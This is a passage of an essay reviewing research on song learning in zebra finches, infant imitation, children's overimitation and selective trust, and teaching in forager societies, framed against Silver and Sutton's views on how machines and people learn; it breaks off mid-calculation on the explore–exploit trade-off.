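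They then used some of these isolates as tutors, housing each with one young, unrelated male at a time. The pupils typically copied all of the tutor's syllables and invented none, but they changed them in consistent ways. They copied syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds accurately and shortened longer ones, in one case from 367 milliseconds to 243. If one syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupil sang it less often than the tutor did.

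Some of the pupils then became tutors, and so did some of their pupils. Within three to four generations, the songs had become much like those of normal finches. On one score for the fine structure of the sound, isolates averaged 1.3, their pupils 0.3, later generations 0.03 and normal birds −0.4. The eight later-generation birds were statistically indistinguishable from normal ones on this score, though they still held sounds steady for longer. Fehér and colleagues also started a colony with one isolate and three females in a disused refrigerator, and its songs changed in much the same way.

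They explain the drift with a simple model in which a pupil whose tutor's song scores *x* will score *m* + *cx* on average. If *c* is less than 1, the songs settle at *m*/(1 − *c*), and each generation's distance from that value is *c* times the previous generation's. If *c* is 1 and *m* is zero, pupils copy without bias, and random errors gradually move the song further from the original in no particular direction. They estimated *c* at 0.86. The actual songs covered more than half the distance to normal in the first generation, so the model seems to predict the direction of change correctly but underestimate its speed.

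Silver and Sutton worry that machines trained on human data will inherit human mistakes. Young finches inherit their tutors' oddities, and they will copy a bird raised in isolation even when normal adults are around. Yet the oddities faded over generations, without any male having to test his song on a female. Fehér and colleagues compare this to the deaf children in Nicaragua who developed their own sign language. But the finches' correction depends on biases that probably come from evolution, and it only leads back to the kind of song their species already sings, so it doesn't support the hope that copying will lead to discoveries.

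### Company during practice

Other birds can help a young finch learn to sing, though researchers often describe its practice as solitary because birds can improve without any outside reward. In *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* (2024), Bistere, Gomez-Guzman and colleagues let young males play a recorded song by pecking a key. Males housed with a female developed songs with a median similarity to the recording of 46%, compared with 28% for males housed alone. Birds that had never heard the recording scored about 32%, so the typical male housed alone had apparently learned nothing from it.

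The female doesn't sing, so she can't have been giving him a song to copy, but she may have been giving him feedback. In a follow-up with five males, the three whose companions called more and more during their practice copied the recording best. Those females may have called more because the males were singing better. But in *Female Social Feedback Reveals Non-imitative Mechanisms of Vocal Learning in Zebra Finches* (2019), Carouso-Peck and Goldstein provided experimental evidence that a female's visible responses to a young male's practice, such as fluffing up her feathers, improve his song.

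### Babbling and the people who respond to it

The psychologist Michael Goldstein has run similar experiments with human babies. In a 2003 experiment described by KSL, a Utah news outlet, mothers and babies went through three ten-minute sessions. During the middle session, one group of mothers responded, without talking, when their babies babbled. A second group of 15 mothers responded when Goldstein cued them, so their babies got as much attention, but its timing was unrelated to their babbling. Babies in the first group began to babble more, and their babbling became more advanced, while babies in the second group didn't change.

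These mothers were silent, so they gave their babies no sounds to copy. They rewarded the babies instead, much as a trainer rewards a dog.

In a later experiment, reported in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008) by Goldstein and Schwade, the mothers of nine-and-a-half-month-old babies did speak. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers responded to babbling with a vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies who heard vowels began to make more vowels, and babies who heard words made more consonant-vowel syllables. They picked up the pattern without repeating the particular sounds, as if a baby who heard "daddy" had started saying "baba". When the mother's speech wasn't timed to the babbling, babies didn't pick up the pattern.

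This result depended on babies hearing a pattern from their mothers just after making a sound of their own. Hearing speech wasn't enough, since the babies whose mothers spoke at the wrong times heard it too. Attention alone would have encouraged whatever sounds a baby was already making.

Babies also notice the effects of their voices when no other person is involved. In *Did I just do that?*, six-month-olds learned within five minutes that their sounds made colorful shapes appear on a tablet.

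But babies differ from finches in some ways. *Cognitive Components of Vocal Communication* calls birdsong a poor model for babbling, because song is mainly a male courtship display that develops around puberty, whereas babies of both sexes babble in their first year. A finch also perfects one short song, while a child learns sounds that she will recombine into sentences nobody has said before.

A more serious problem is that toddlers don't seem to check their speech as finches check their songs. *Speech Production From a Developmental Perspective* describes experiments in which researchers altered how children heard their own voices as they spoke. Toddlers did not adjust when their vowels sounded wrong. Four-year-olds did, but returned to their old pronunciation immediately afterwards. Toddlers may rely more on how other people respond, which would fit Goldstein's results, or they may be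 content with a vowel that is roughly right. In either case, the finch studies are not good evidence that a one-year-old learns words by comparing each attempt with a precise memory.

### Copying the target and practicing the action

A young finch gets the song he aims for from his father, but he has to find the muscle commands himself. Let *a* be a set of commands and *f*(*a*) the sound they produce in his own throat. His father gives him a sound, *s*, and he searches for commands that make *f*(*a*) close to *s*. In imitation learning as engineers use the term, his father would give him *a*.

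Biologists call this imitation, and the finished song is a copy, but the word could obscure the fact that the bird has to practice the song many thousands of times. Saying only that he learns from experience would be just as misleading, because the isolates also practiced but, without a tutor's song to aim at, developed an abnormal one.

Sutton said that infants have no examples for their actions, which is true of finches and probably of babies too. But he was wrong to infer from this that imitation hardly matters. A finch judges his attempts by a song he copied from another bird, so the copying determines what he learns from practice. Silver and Sutton want machines to get their rewards from the environment, but a finch's reward seems to depend on his memory of his father's song.

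Sutton could fairly reply that the search relies on dopamine and the basal ganglia, which squirrels share with other vertebrates. But as far as anyone knows, squirrels don't learn their calls by listening to other squirrels. Someone who studied only squirrels could learn a great deal about how an animal practices, but not how it gets a sound to aim for from another animal.

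## What children copy and whom they believe

A child who can imitate still needs a way to choose what and whom to imitate. A boy learning to hunt seals should copy how his uncle makes bait, but not how his uncle coughs while making it. If his uncle rarely catches anything, the boy would do better to watch someone else.

Patel's seal hunt also depends on learners copying steps whose purpose they can't see. Psychologists have used lamps and puzzle boxes to test what children copy, and older children often copy even steps that visibly do nothing.

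### Switching on a lamp with the forehead

In 1988 Meltzoff reported that 14-month-olds would copy an odd way of switching on a light box. They watched an adult bend forward and touch the box with the forehead, though a hand would have worked better. When they got the box a week later, 8 of the 12 babies did the same, while none of the babies who hadn't seen the demonstration did.

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király suspected that the babies had noticed this too. In their 2002 version, the adult pretended to be cold and put a blanket around her shoulders. For 13 babies, she left her hands free on the table while she touched the lamp with her forehead. For 14 others, she held the blanket closed with both hands. A week later, 69% of the first group touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of the second.

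The researchers concluded that babies imitate rationally. If an adult touches the lamp with her head when her hands are free, she presumably has a reason, so the baby tries it too. If her hands are busy, she has no better option, but the baby can simply use its hands. All the babies in both groups also touched the lamp with their hands.

This asks a lot of a one-year-old, as Paulus (2012) argues in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* The baby has to work out what else the adult could have done and relate the adult's body to her own. Yet in an experiment by Paulus and a colleague, two-and-a-half-year-olds had trouble choosing whether a tall or a short person should fetch something from a high cupboard. Choosing a helper may be harder than understanding an action one has just watched, so the result doesn't prove that babies can't do this reasoning, but it is a reason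 to look for a simpler explanation.

One simpler explanation is that the babies copied the movement that was easier for them. A baby who leans over a lamp usually puts her hands on the table to steady herself, and the adult with free hands had hers there too. To test this, Paulus and his colleagues had an adult rest her hands on the table with a ball in each. Her hands were busy, yet babies often copied the head touch. They copied it less when she held her free hands in the air.

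But posture can't explain everything. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes another experiment in which 12-month-olds copied selectively only if the adult's hands were tied to the table. The babies copied less even though the adult's hands were where they could match them.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested that an adult who suddenly wraps herself in a blanket looks so strange that babies pay less attention to her head. They first repeated the original experiment and got much the same result, with 71% of babies copying when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were busy. With a third group, the adult wrapped herself up at the start and spent five minutes kicking a ball to the baby, so that the blanket was no longer a surprise.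 Her hands were as busy as before, so rational imitation predicts that few babies would copy the head touch, but 11 of 15 (73%) did. The researchers also tried distracting babies with two red smiley faces while the adult's hands were free. This had less effect, as 8 of 15 babies still copied her, which was not reliably different from either original condition.

Gergely and Király have since changed their explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely), they admit that the first version was close to unfalsifiable, because it counted both copying and not copying as rational. They repeated the experiment and again found a large difference when the adult made eye contact and called the baby by name. In that condition, 65% of babies copied the action when the adult's hands were free and 24% when they were busy. When the baby watched from two meters away and the adult ignored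 her, the figures were 29% and 44%, which is not a reliable difference. They now think that babies treat an action as something to learn when an adult addresses it to them. Babies looked at the adult for about as long in every condition, but this doesn't rule out Beisert's explanation, which is about which part of the scene they attend to.

Heimann and colleagues found no difference when they tested 63 Swedish children aged 13 to 16 months, some in a laboratory and some at home or at day care. 46% copied the head touch whether or not they could see the adult's hands. The adult in this study didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the children had less help in understanding what the blanket was for. But if babies reason about whether an adult's hands are free, they shouldn't need to be told that she is cold.

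Several laboratories, including some that reject Gergely's first explanation, have found that babies copy the head touch more when the adult's hands are free. The evidence that babies do this by reasoning is much weaker.

Király and colleagues also looked at how the 28 babies who used their heads in the first experiment did it. On their first try with the head, only three used the forehead, as the adult had. Ten used their mouths, others used a nose or a cheek, and eight only brought their heads close to the lamp. All of them had tried their hands first, which worked every time, while only about two-thirds lit the lamp with their heads. When the adult stopped just short of the lamp and no light came on, only 1 baby in 14 copied her. The babies who used their heads seem to have learned that the lamp comes on and that heads are somehow involved, and then found their own way of touching it.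 This is closer to emulation than to imitation, as Sutton would expect.

### Children, chimpanzees and a puzzle box

Older children copy much more exactly. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) built a box with a reward in a tube behind a small door at the front. A hole in the top led only to a barrier. A demonstrator removed a bolt, poked a stick into the top hole, then opened the door and used the stick to get the reward. Removing the bolt and poking the stick into the top hole did nothing to help get the reward, but the observer could see that only if the box was transparent, so the researchers used one transparent box and one opaque box.

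They tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-olds at nurseries in Scotland. For each group, the table shows the median share of a learner's pokes that went into the useless top hole.

| Learners | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
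| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The children copied the useless step whether or not they could see what it did, while the chimpanzees copied it only when they couldn't see. Chimpanzees that began with the transparent box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one, as if they remembered what was inside.

In other tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that couldn't, and usually avoided a rake with a barrier in its way, so they probably saw that the stick couldn't get through. Other studies suggest that children of this age also understand such physical limits, so the children probably weren't simply less capable.

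The children also almost always copied the method they had seen, whether the demonstrator pushed the bolt out from one side or dragged it out from the other. Most of the chimpanzees instead found a gap behind the bolt and poked the stick through it. But they tended to copy how the demonstrator opened the door, so chimpanzees can imitate too.

A desire to please the adult probably doesn't explain the copying. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment, she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, and then left the room. A hidden camera showed that the children still copied the useless steps. Many put the bolt and door back before calling her in, which removed the evidence of how well they had copied her.

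### Why children copy useless steps

Psychologists call this overimitation, a term from Lyons, Young and Keil's *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). The researchers tried to stop it by training three- to five-year-olds to identify the unnecessary part of a demonstration, such as stroking a plastic jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children still copied unnecessary steps on new objects, even when the adult had told them to do only what was necessary. Lyons and colleagues concluded that a child who watches an adult operate an unfamiliar object comes to believe that all of the adult's actions help to make it work.

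This explains why warnings have so little effect. It also fits another of their results, that four-year-olds don't copy a useless step if it breaks the rule that objects must touch to affect each other. A child who was just doing what adults do would have no reason to make that exception.

But many people copy steps they don't believe in. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight a task with familiar objects, where it was easy to see which actions mattered, and later asked how sensible each action had been. Children tended to copy even actions they rated as silly, and older children copied more than younger ones. Overimitation also keeps increasing after childhood, and adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool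 Actions in Adult Humans Best Explained as the Result of an Evolved Conformist Bias?* This is evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause, because people should misunderstand less as they get older and so copy fewer useless steps.

Children may instead think the useless step is part of how the thing is done. Clinking glasses does nothing for the drink, but skipping the clink at a wedding would be a mistake. The psychologist Ben Kenward found that preschoolers copied steps they had already discovered were unnecessary, and insisted that someone else do them too.

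Children may also copy to get along with someone. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank, four-year-olds watched one adult open a box using unnecessary steps and another open it without them. The children copied the unnecessary steps less when the efficient adult handed them the box. They still copied some, so the wish to please the person in front of them can't be the whole explanation.

Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, removed most of the social pressure by disguising a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A team member posing as a visitor used both useful and useless steps to get a reward out of it. Most of the children and adults who watched and then tried it copied every useless step. They didn't know they were in an experiment, so they weren't obeying an experimenter, though they may have thought this was how the exhibit was supposed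 to work.

Copying everything can also be sensible when a learner doesn't know which steps matter. Suppose a step takes *c* seconds, is necessary with probability *q*, and leaving it out when it is necessary wastes *L* seconds. Copying it is worthwhile whenever *qL* > *c*. If the step takes five seconds and wrongly leaving it out wastes an hour, the learner should copy it unless she is about 99.9% sure that it's useless. If wrongly leaving it out means eating poison, she should be surer still. She can try leaving out steps later, one at a time, and see what happens.

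People drop only a few of the unnecessary actions on later attempts. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, adults and children performed 46% of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box and 38% on their third.

The chimpanzees followed this policy better than the children did. They copied the step when its effect was hidden and skipped it when they could see that it had none. A child at a transparent box has little to gain from the useless step, since she could go back and do it if the door turned out not to be enough. If the policy explains why she copies the step anyway, she must be applying it out of habit where it doesn't help. Such a habit would make some sense, because a child meets many objects whose workings she can't see and few transparent puzzle boxes.

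More than one of these explanations may apply to the same child. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind people equally at first, but preferred to copy the kind ones once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. This would make sense if children copy to get the task done while they know only one way to do it, and let their feelings about people affect their choice once they have alternatives.

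Researchers have found overimitation in several cultures, and *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys copy useless steps more than girls do. But overimitation isn't equally strong everywhere. In 2015 Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett tested the Aka, who live by hunting and gathering in the Congo Basin. Most of the Aka children who got the reward did so in their own way, without all the useless steps, while few of the adults did. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that overimitation is a fixed part of childhood, and it fits better with the idea that people learn when exact copying matters in their society.

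### Choosing between informants

A child who believed everybody would soon believe contradictory things. Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris developed the usual way of testing how children choose whom to believe. Two people name objects the child already knows, and one gets them right while the other makes mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. The two then give different names for an object she has never seen. The experimenter asks the child to choose which person to ask, or which name she thinks is correct.

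Preschoolers tend to side with the person who has been right before. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* places the start of this tendency at about age three, and *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes it as robust from about four. Three-year-olds also favor people with expertise in the subject, and preschoolers learn more readily from speakers who sound confident than from those who hesitate.

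Some of their other preferences have less to do with knowledge. *Development of strategic social information seeking* reports that when two informants seem equally reliable, children favor one who is like them, for example someone of the same gender or with a native accent. They also favor people who are older, stronger, nicer or more familiar. Being strong doesn't help anyone name an object, though a familiar person may well be a better guide to local customs than a stranger.

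In 2009, Kathleen Corriveau and Harris tested whether young children trust a familiar teacher even when she is inaccurate. At first, three-, four- and five-year-olds all trusted a teacher they knew over one they didn't. Some of them then heard the familiar teacher get the names of ordinary objects wrong while the other teacher got them right. This made little difference to the three-year-olds, but the four-year-olds began to lose trust in her, and the five-year-olds lost more. This suggests that accuracy starts to outweigh familiarity at around four or five.

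Whether accuracy keeps gaining influence as children get older depends on what it competes with. In *Group conquers efficacy*, researchers put children into arbitrary groups and showed them two people pressing different buttons, with the person from the child's own group succeeding less often than the outsider. Four-year-olds split about evenly between the two, but 75% of six-year-olds copied the less successful member of their own group. They knew which button was better, since 88% of six-year-olds chose the more successful person when both belonged to their group. Children can copy someone without believing her, and the six-year-olds may have cared more about belonging than about making the button work.

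Children can also go by what most people say, but this is only useful if those people formed their opinions independently. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they answer independently and all agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If two of them repeat the first, they are right only 70% of the time. It is unclear whether three-year-olds notice this difference. They may be judging the speaker rather than the quality of her knowledge.

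### Whether selective copying needs special mechanisms

Ordinary attention and association might explain much of this selectivity. For the head touch, the best evidence is that babies copied the wrapped-up adult once they were used to her blanket. Some researchers have also reported rational imitation in chimpanzees and dogs, but Paulus points out that in another set of experiments, chimpanzees couldn't tell which of two people had the use of her arms or legs and so could pass them food. If chimpanzees can't work that out, their selective copying probably has a simpler cause, and the same may be true of babies.

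Trust could begin in a similar way. A child who hears a ball called a shoe notices that something is wrong, and may connect the speaker with that sense of wrongness without thinking about what the speaker knows. *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* distinguishes this kind of general impression from reasoning about a person's knowledge and abilities. A general impression can't easily explain why children prefer an expert only on the expert's own subject, so by preschool age they probably also do some of this reasoning.

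Sutton could welcome these simpler explanations, but overimitation is harder to reconcile with his view. The children in Horner and Whiten's study copied a demonstrated sequence, including its useless steps, even when they were alone and a shorter way was plainly visible. A young hunter would have to copy in the same way to learn a recipe that nobody can explain. Still, copying a few steps to get a sticker is much easier than learning to hunt seals, and the children already knew how to push, pull and poke.

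Selective trust gives a child some protection against the inherited mistakes that worry Silver and Sutton. But she can only judge an informant against what she already believes, and she learned most of the names she knows from other people. She will notice the mistake if one adult calls a ball a shoe, but if everyone around her explains illness by spirits, she is likely to distrust a person who explains it another way.

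## How teaching passes knowledge to children

In most experiments on copying, an adult does something and leaves the child to work out which parts matter. A teacher helps with this by choosing what to show and making clear that the demonstration is for the child. Even babies may respond to signals that a demonstration is for them. In the lamp experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, whether the adult's hands were free affected the baby's copying only if she had made eye contact with the baby and called it by name.

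### Signals that mark a lesson

That result fits Csibra and Gergely's theory in *Natural pedagogy* (2009) that evolution has adapted human communication for passing on general knowledge. If someone shows you how to open a milk carton, you learn from that one example how to open cartons of that kind. If you merely noticed a stranger opening one, you might have to watch several more people before you knew which movements were necessary and which were the stranger's habits.

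According to the theory, babies can take this shortcut before they understand words. They can tell that somebody is addressing them when that person makes eye contact, says their name, or speaks in the high, sing-song voice adults use with babies. They then look for what the adult is referring to, and assume that what they learn about it is true of other things of the same kind.

Senju and Csibra reported in 2008 that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first made eye contact or greeted them in that voice. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, suspected that any striking movement would have the same effect. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman who sat between two toys and turned to look at one of them. The babies tended to look at the same toy if she had first looked straight at them, or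 if she had kept her eyes down and shivered, but not if she had kept her eyes down and done nothing. Shivering is not a way of addressing anyone, but the babies had watched her head for about 1.5 seconds both when she shivered and when she made eye contact, compared with 1.2 seconds when she did nothing. Attention alone could therefore explain the results.

The result for shivering is fragile, since it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient. It also doesn't bear on the theory's boldest claim, that babies treat what an adult shows them as general knowledge. If eye contact only raised attention, a baby should remember everything about an object better. If the theory is right, she should remember what would help her recognize another object of that kind, such as its shape, and may forget where this one was.

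In 2008, Yoon, Johnson and Csibra tested whether the way an adult behaves towards nine-month-olds affects which changes to an object they notice. In some videos a woman greeted the baby and pointed at an object, and in others she spoke without looking at the baby and reached for it. Screens then hid the object for five seconds. When the screens opened, the object was unchanged, had moved, or had been swapped for another. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect. They looked longer at a new object after the greeting, and at a moved object after the reach.

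More attention can't easily explain that pattern, but other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. In *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues failed in two attempts, the second with changes that Csibra had suggested. In the first, 6 of 24 babies showed the original pattern, about as many as expected by chance. In *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023) found one of the effect's two parts in 36 German babies. Eye contact made the babies look longer at a new object, but it didn't affect how they responded when the object moved. The results were the same for another 36 babies, who watched two adults make eye contact with each other and never look at the baby.

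If babies learn in the same way from watching two other people, being addressed can't explain the difference. *The cultural evolution of teaching* goes further and argues, following Heyes, that the evidence that babies are born ready to be taught is unsound. For example, babies don't consistently prefer a direct gaze to an averted one. Adults' signals do seem to help babies learn, but there is little good evidence that babies are born expecting general knowledge to follow those signals.

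### What children infer from a lesson

By age four, children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy they had built from colored pipes, with four features. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up when a child pressed a hidden button, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes held a mirror.

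The experimenter told one group of children that she would show them how her toy worked, and made it squeak. She did the same for a second group, but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and had made it squeak by accident. The fourth group saw no demonstration. She told all the children to see if they could figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

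| What the adult did | Kinds of action the child tried | Other functions the child found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Made it squeak "by accident" | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The children in the first group also spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaky tube, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident.

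The taught children were wrong about the toy, but their reasoning was sound. Suppose a child thinks there is an even chance that the toy does something else, and that a teacher who knew about it would show it nine times out of ten. If the teacher shows only the squeak, the chance that there is anything else falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

An adult who makes the toy squeak by accident would have done so whether or not it did anything else, so the chance that it does something else stays at 0.5. The interrupted teacher might have been about to show more, so her silence is also weak evidence that the toy only squeaks. She made the same eye contact and said the same words as the other teacher, which suggests that the children were judging what she would have shown them, not just responding to her signals.

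Bonawitz and her colleagues then tested 64 other children, some of whom overheard a lesson meant for somebody else. Those who saw the experimenter teach another child found 0.75 other functions on average, not many more than the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who saw her teach a parent found 1.31. A teacher who leaves something out of a lesson for another child would probably leave it out for you too, but she may leave it out for an adult because the adult already knows it. The children may also have paid less attention to a lesson for a parent, although they learned about the squeak equally well.

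In this experiment the teacher misled the children by showing them one function when she knew all four. A more helpful teacher would have shown all four, and the children would have lost little by exploring less. But no teacher can show a function that nobody has discovered, and pupils who think the lesson was complete are less likely to find it. This is a drawback of teaching for anyone who, like Silver and Sutton, cares most about new knowledge.

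Teaching may limit children's exploration less when it comes after they have made a discovery of their own. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) gave 148 Hungarian preschoolers a similar toy. Some found a function themselves before an adult told them that this was how the toy could be played with. Others watched the adult demonstrate a function and heard a similar comment. Both groups spent about half their time on that function, but the first group tried an average of 5.8 kinds of action and the second 4.4. Children who discovered a function or saw one demonstrated without such a comment tried about 6. The first group also found more further functions than the second, but that difference wasn't reliable. The researchers replaced ten children who couldn't or wouldn't find a function alone, so the children who made their own discovery may have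 been keener explorers to begin with.

A teacher's wording also affects how closely children imitate. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes an experiment in which children copied useless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing "this is how she always does it".

### How common teaching is

Sutton told Patel that formal schooling is an exception and that nobody should base a theory on it. Most human societies have had no schools, but anthropologists disagree about whether those societies had teaching.

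David Lancy, who studied children among the Kpelle of West Africa, concluded that parents there influence their children by example rather than by direct teaching. Henrich, whose work Patel relied on, has also written that most small-scale societies have very little active teaching. Csibra and Gergely reply that Lancy's own book describes demonstrations, apprenticeships and feedback to children practicing difficult skills. They say these societies do teach, but without the Western habit of explaining and justifying in words.

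Barry Hewlett, who has spent much of his career with African foragers, thinks teaching is common among them but easy to miss. In *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* (2026), Bira, Hewlett and Hagen report on 59 children aged 3 to 18 in southern Ethiopia. About half were Koygu, who think of themselves as hunters, and the rest were Nyangatom, who herd cattle. The team followed each child for two hours and recorded 341 occasions of learning, nearly three an hour per child. Teaching made up about a third to three-quarters of the learning, depending on the children's age and group. Koygu children learned more from other children, and Nyangatom children more from their parents and other adults.

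These figures depend on a broad definition of teaching, which includes commands, teasing, answering questions and giving a child a job to do. Biologists who study teaching in animals usually require that the teacher get no immediate benefit from it. An adult who sends a girl for water does benefit immediately, so the errand may not count as teaching by that standard. Lancy and Hewlett could therefore disagree about whether the same errand is teaching.

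Bira and colleagues also asked what people use teaching for. They expected it to be associated with skills that are hard to learn, such as making arrows or hunting large animals, and with knowledge whose point a child can't see by watching, such as marriage rules and medicinal plants. Teaching was associated with the second kind, but hard practical skills were less common in teaching than in other kinds of learning, such as watching, practicing and joining in. The result for practical skills is the more informative of the two, because it suggests that children learn much of what Patel had in mind with his seal hunt while doing it alongside others.

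Other studies of skill learning have found similar results. Lew-Levy, Ringen and colleagues (2021), in *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers*, interviewed people in Tanzania and the Republic of Congo about when, how and from whom they had learned to make a living. The team's earlier work had found that children in both societies learn largely in mixed-age playgroups, away from adults, where they instruct and correct each other. Adults teach BaYaka children more as the children get older, but this isn't so among the Hadza. According to Bira and colleagues, the interviews showed no strong link between a task's difficulty and the age at which people learned it. In Fiji, another team found that people did learn harder tasks later, and more often from adults other than their parents, but were no more likely to have been taught them.

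Storytelling is a kind of teaching that these studies can easily overlook. Scalise Sugiyama (2017), in *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies*, notes that storytellers face their audience, vary their voices, exaggerate their gestures and repeat themselves, much as adults do with babies. A Crow audience in North America had to answer "yes" after every sentence or two, and when nobody did, the storyteller stopped, knowing they had fallen asleep. Hunters in many societies learn a lot about animals by listening to accounts of other people's hunts.

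Storytellers may do these things just to keep people listening, so the behavior isn't strong evidence for Csibra and Gergely's theory. But stories give listeners information about events they never saw. A boy who has heard how a wounded animal attacked a hunter can be careful the first time he meets a wounded animal.

### Combining advice with experience

He still has to decide how far to trust the story once he starts hunting himself. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, propose that people treat advice and experience as two kinds of evidence about the same thing. If *T* is a theory of how the world works, *E* what the learner has seen and *L* what someone has told her, then

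P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*).

In words, a theory gains support if it makes both the experience and the advice likely, and if it was plausible to start with.

Suppose a woman playing an unfamiliar video game thinks there is a one in five chance that yellow squares are deadly, or odds of 1 to 4. An earlier player has left her the message "avoid yellow". If a player is nine times as likely to write that when yellow squares are deadly as when they are harmless, the odds become 9 to 4. She then sees yellow squares chasing her, which she considers three times as likely if they are deadly than if they are not. The odds are now 27 to 4, or a probability of about 87%. If she later touches a yellow square and survives, she can discard the advice.

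Colas and colleagues built a program that learns games in this way. It considers many possible sets of rules, simulates each to see how well it fits what has happened so far, and plans its moves accordingly. To judge how well a set of rules explains a piece of advice, it describes the rules to a language model and calculates how likely the model is to write that advice.

The study compared the program with 120 people, each of whom played five of ten simple games without knowing the rules. A third had only their own experience, a third also read advice from an earlier human player, and a third also read advice written by the program. Human advice cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. The program's advice helped people about as much as human advice did. In four of the games, players whose advice warned them of dangers died 37%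 to 67% less often. In a game that required combining objects, players who knew this found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster.

About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a player wrongly told that green blocks were dangerous never touched them in the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times. Under the formula, experience can correct bad advice, but a warning can keep the learner from having that experience.

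The researchers also ran chains of ten copies of the program. Each copy had two lives to learn a game before writing advice for the next. Later copies generally did much better than the first. But in a game with two good strategies, a message could describe only one, and performance sometimes dropped when later copies didn't explore the other. Similarly, the children in Bonawitz's study missed functions of a toy because they explored less after being taught one of them.

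### Practice that a teacher arranges

Advice helped people least in games that depended on quick reactions, since reading about a movement can't replace practicing it. But a teacher can make practice easier. Adult meerkats give their pups dead, disabled or intact scorpions, depending on how well the pups can handle them. The pups learn to kill scorpions by trying, without needing a demonstration.

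According to Lew-Levy and colleagues, Hadza adults don't see themselves as children's main teachers. But they make children small bows and digging sticks that work, and encourage them to use these while foraging with friends. The children regularly collect a quarter to a half of the calories they need. BaYaka adults consider teaching an important duty of parents, yet the small tools they make are less likely to work, and their children bring home little food. The forest where the BaYaka live may be a harder place for children to forage, but parents seem able to provide a lot of useful practice without thinking of it as teaching.

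Correction also makes practice more useful. Scalise Sugiyama quotes a description of how young Kutchin men in the North American subarctic learned to hunt. They watched, tried for themselves, and then had their mistakes corrected, with no verbal instruction beforehand. A young man who misses a shot knows only that something went wrong. If an uncle saw his elbow drop and tells him, he doesn't have to search for the mistake by changing his grip and then his stance.

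Elders choose what a new hunter should see, give him easier tasks before harder ones, and notice mistakes that he can't. Patel said that the hunter has to watch the elders and copy them, perhaps with small adjustments, which leaves out this teaching. The hunter still learns largely by acting and seeing what happens, as Sutton would expect, but other people have arranged much of that experience so that he learns more from it.

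## How children explore and how seldom they invent tools

Adults arrange only part of what a child experiences. The children in Bonawitz's study who hadn't had a lesson tried all sorts of things with the toy. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks humans evolved a long childhood largely because it let them explore like this.

Raising a human child takes many years and a lot of food. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, but children in foraging societies can't support themselves until they are at least 15. At rest, a four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of her calories, compared with about 20% for an adult. Henrich and others have suggested that children need this time to learn adult skills from their elders. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues instead that children's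 minds work differently from adults', in ways that suit them to exploring while somebody else looks after them.

### Why exploration should come first

Suppose a machine has two levers. A player knows that the left one pays out a coin half the time, but she has never tried the right one. She thinks there is a one in five chance that it always pays and a four in five chance that it never does. If she has *N* pulls left and tries the right lever first, she will earn on average

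0.2*N* + 0.8 × 0.5(*N* − 1) = 0.6*N* − 0.4

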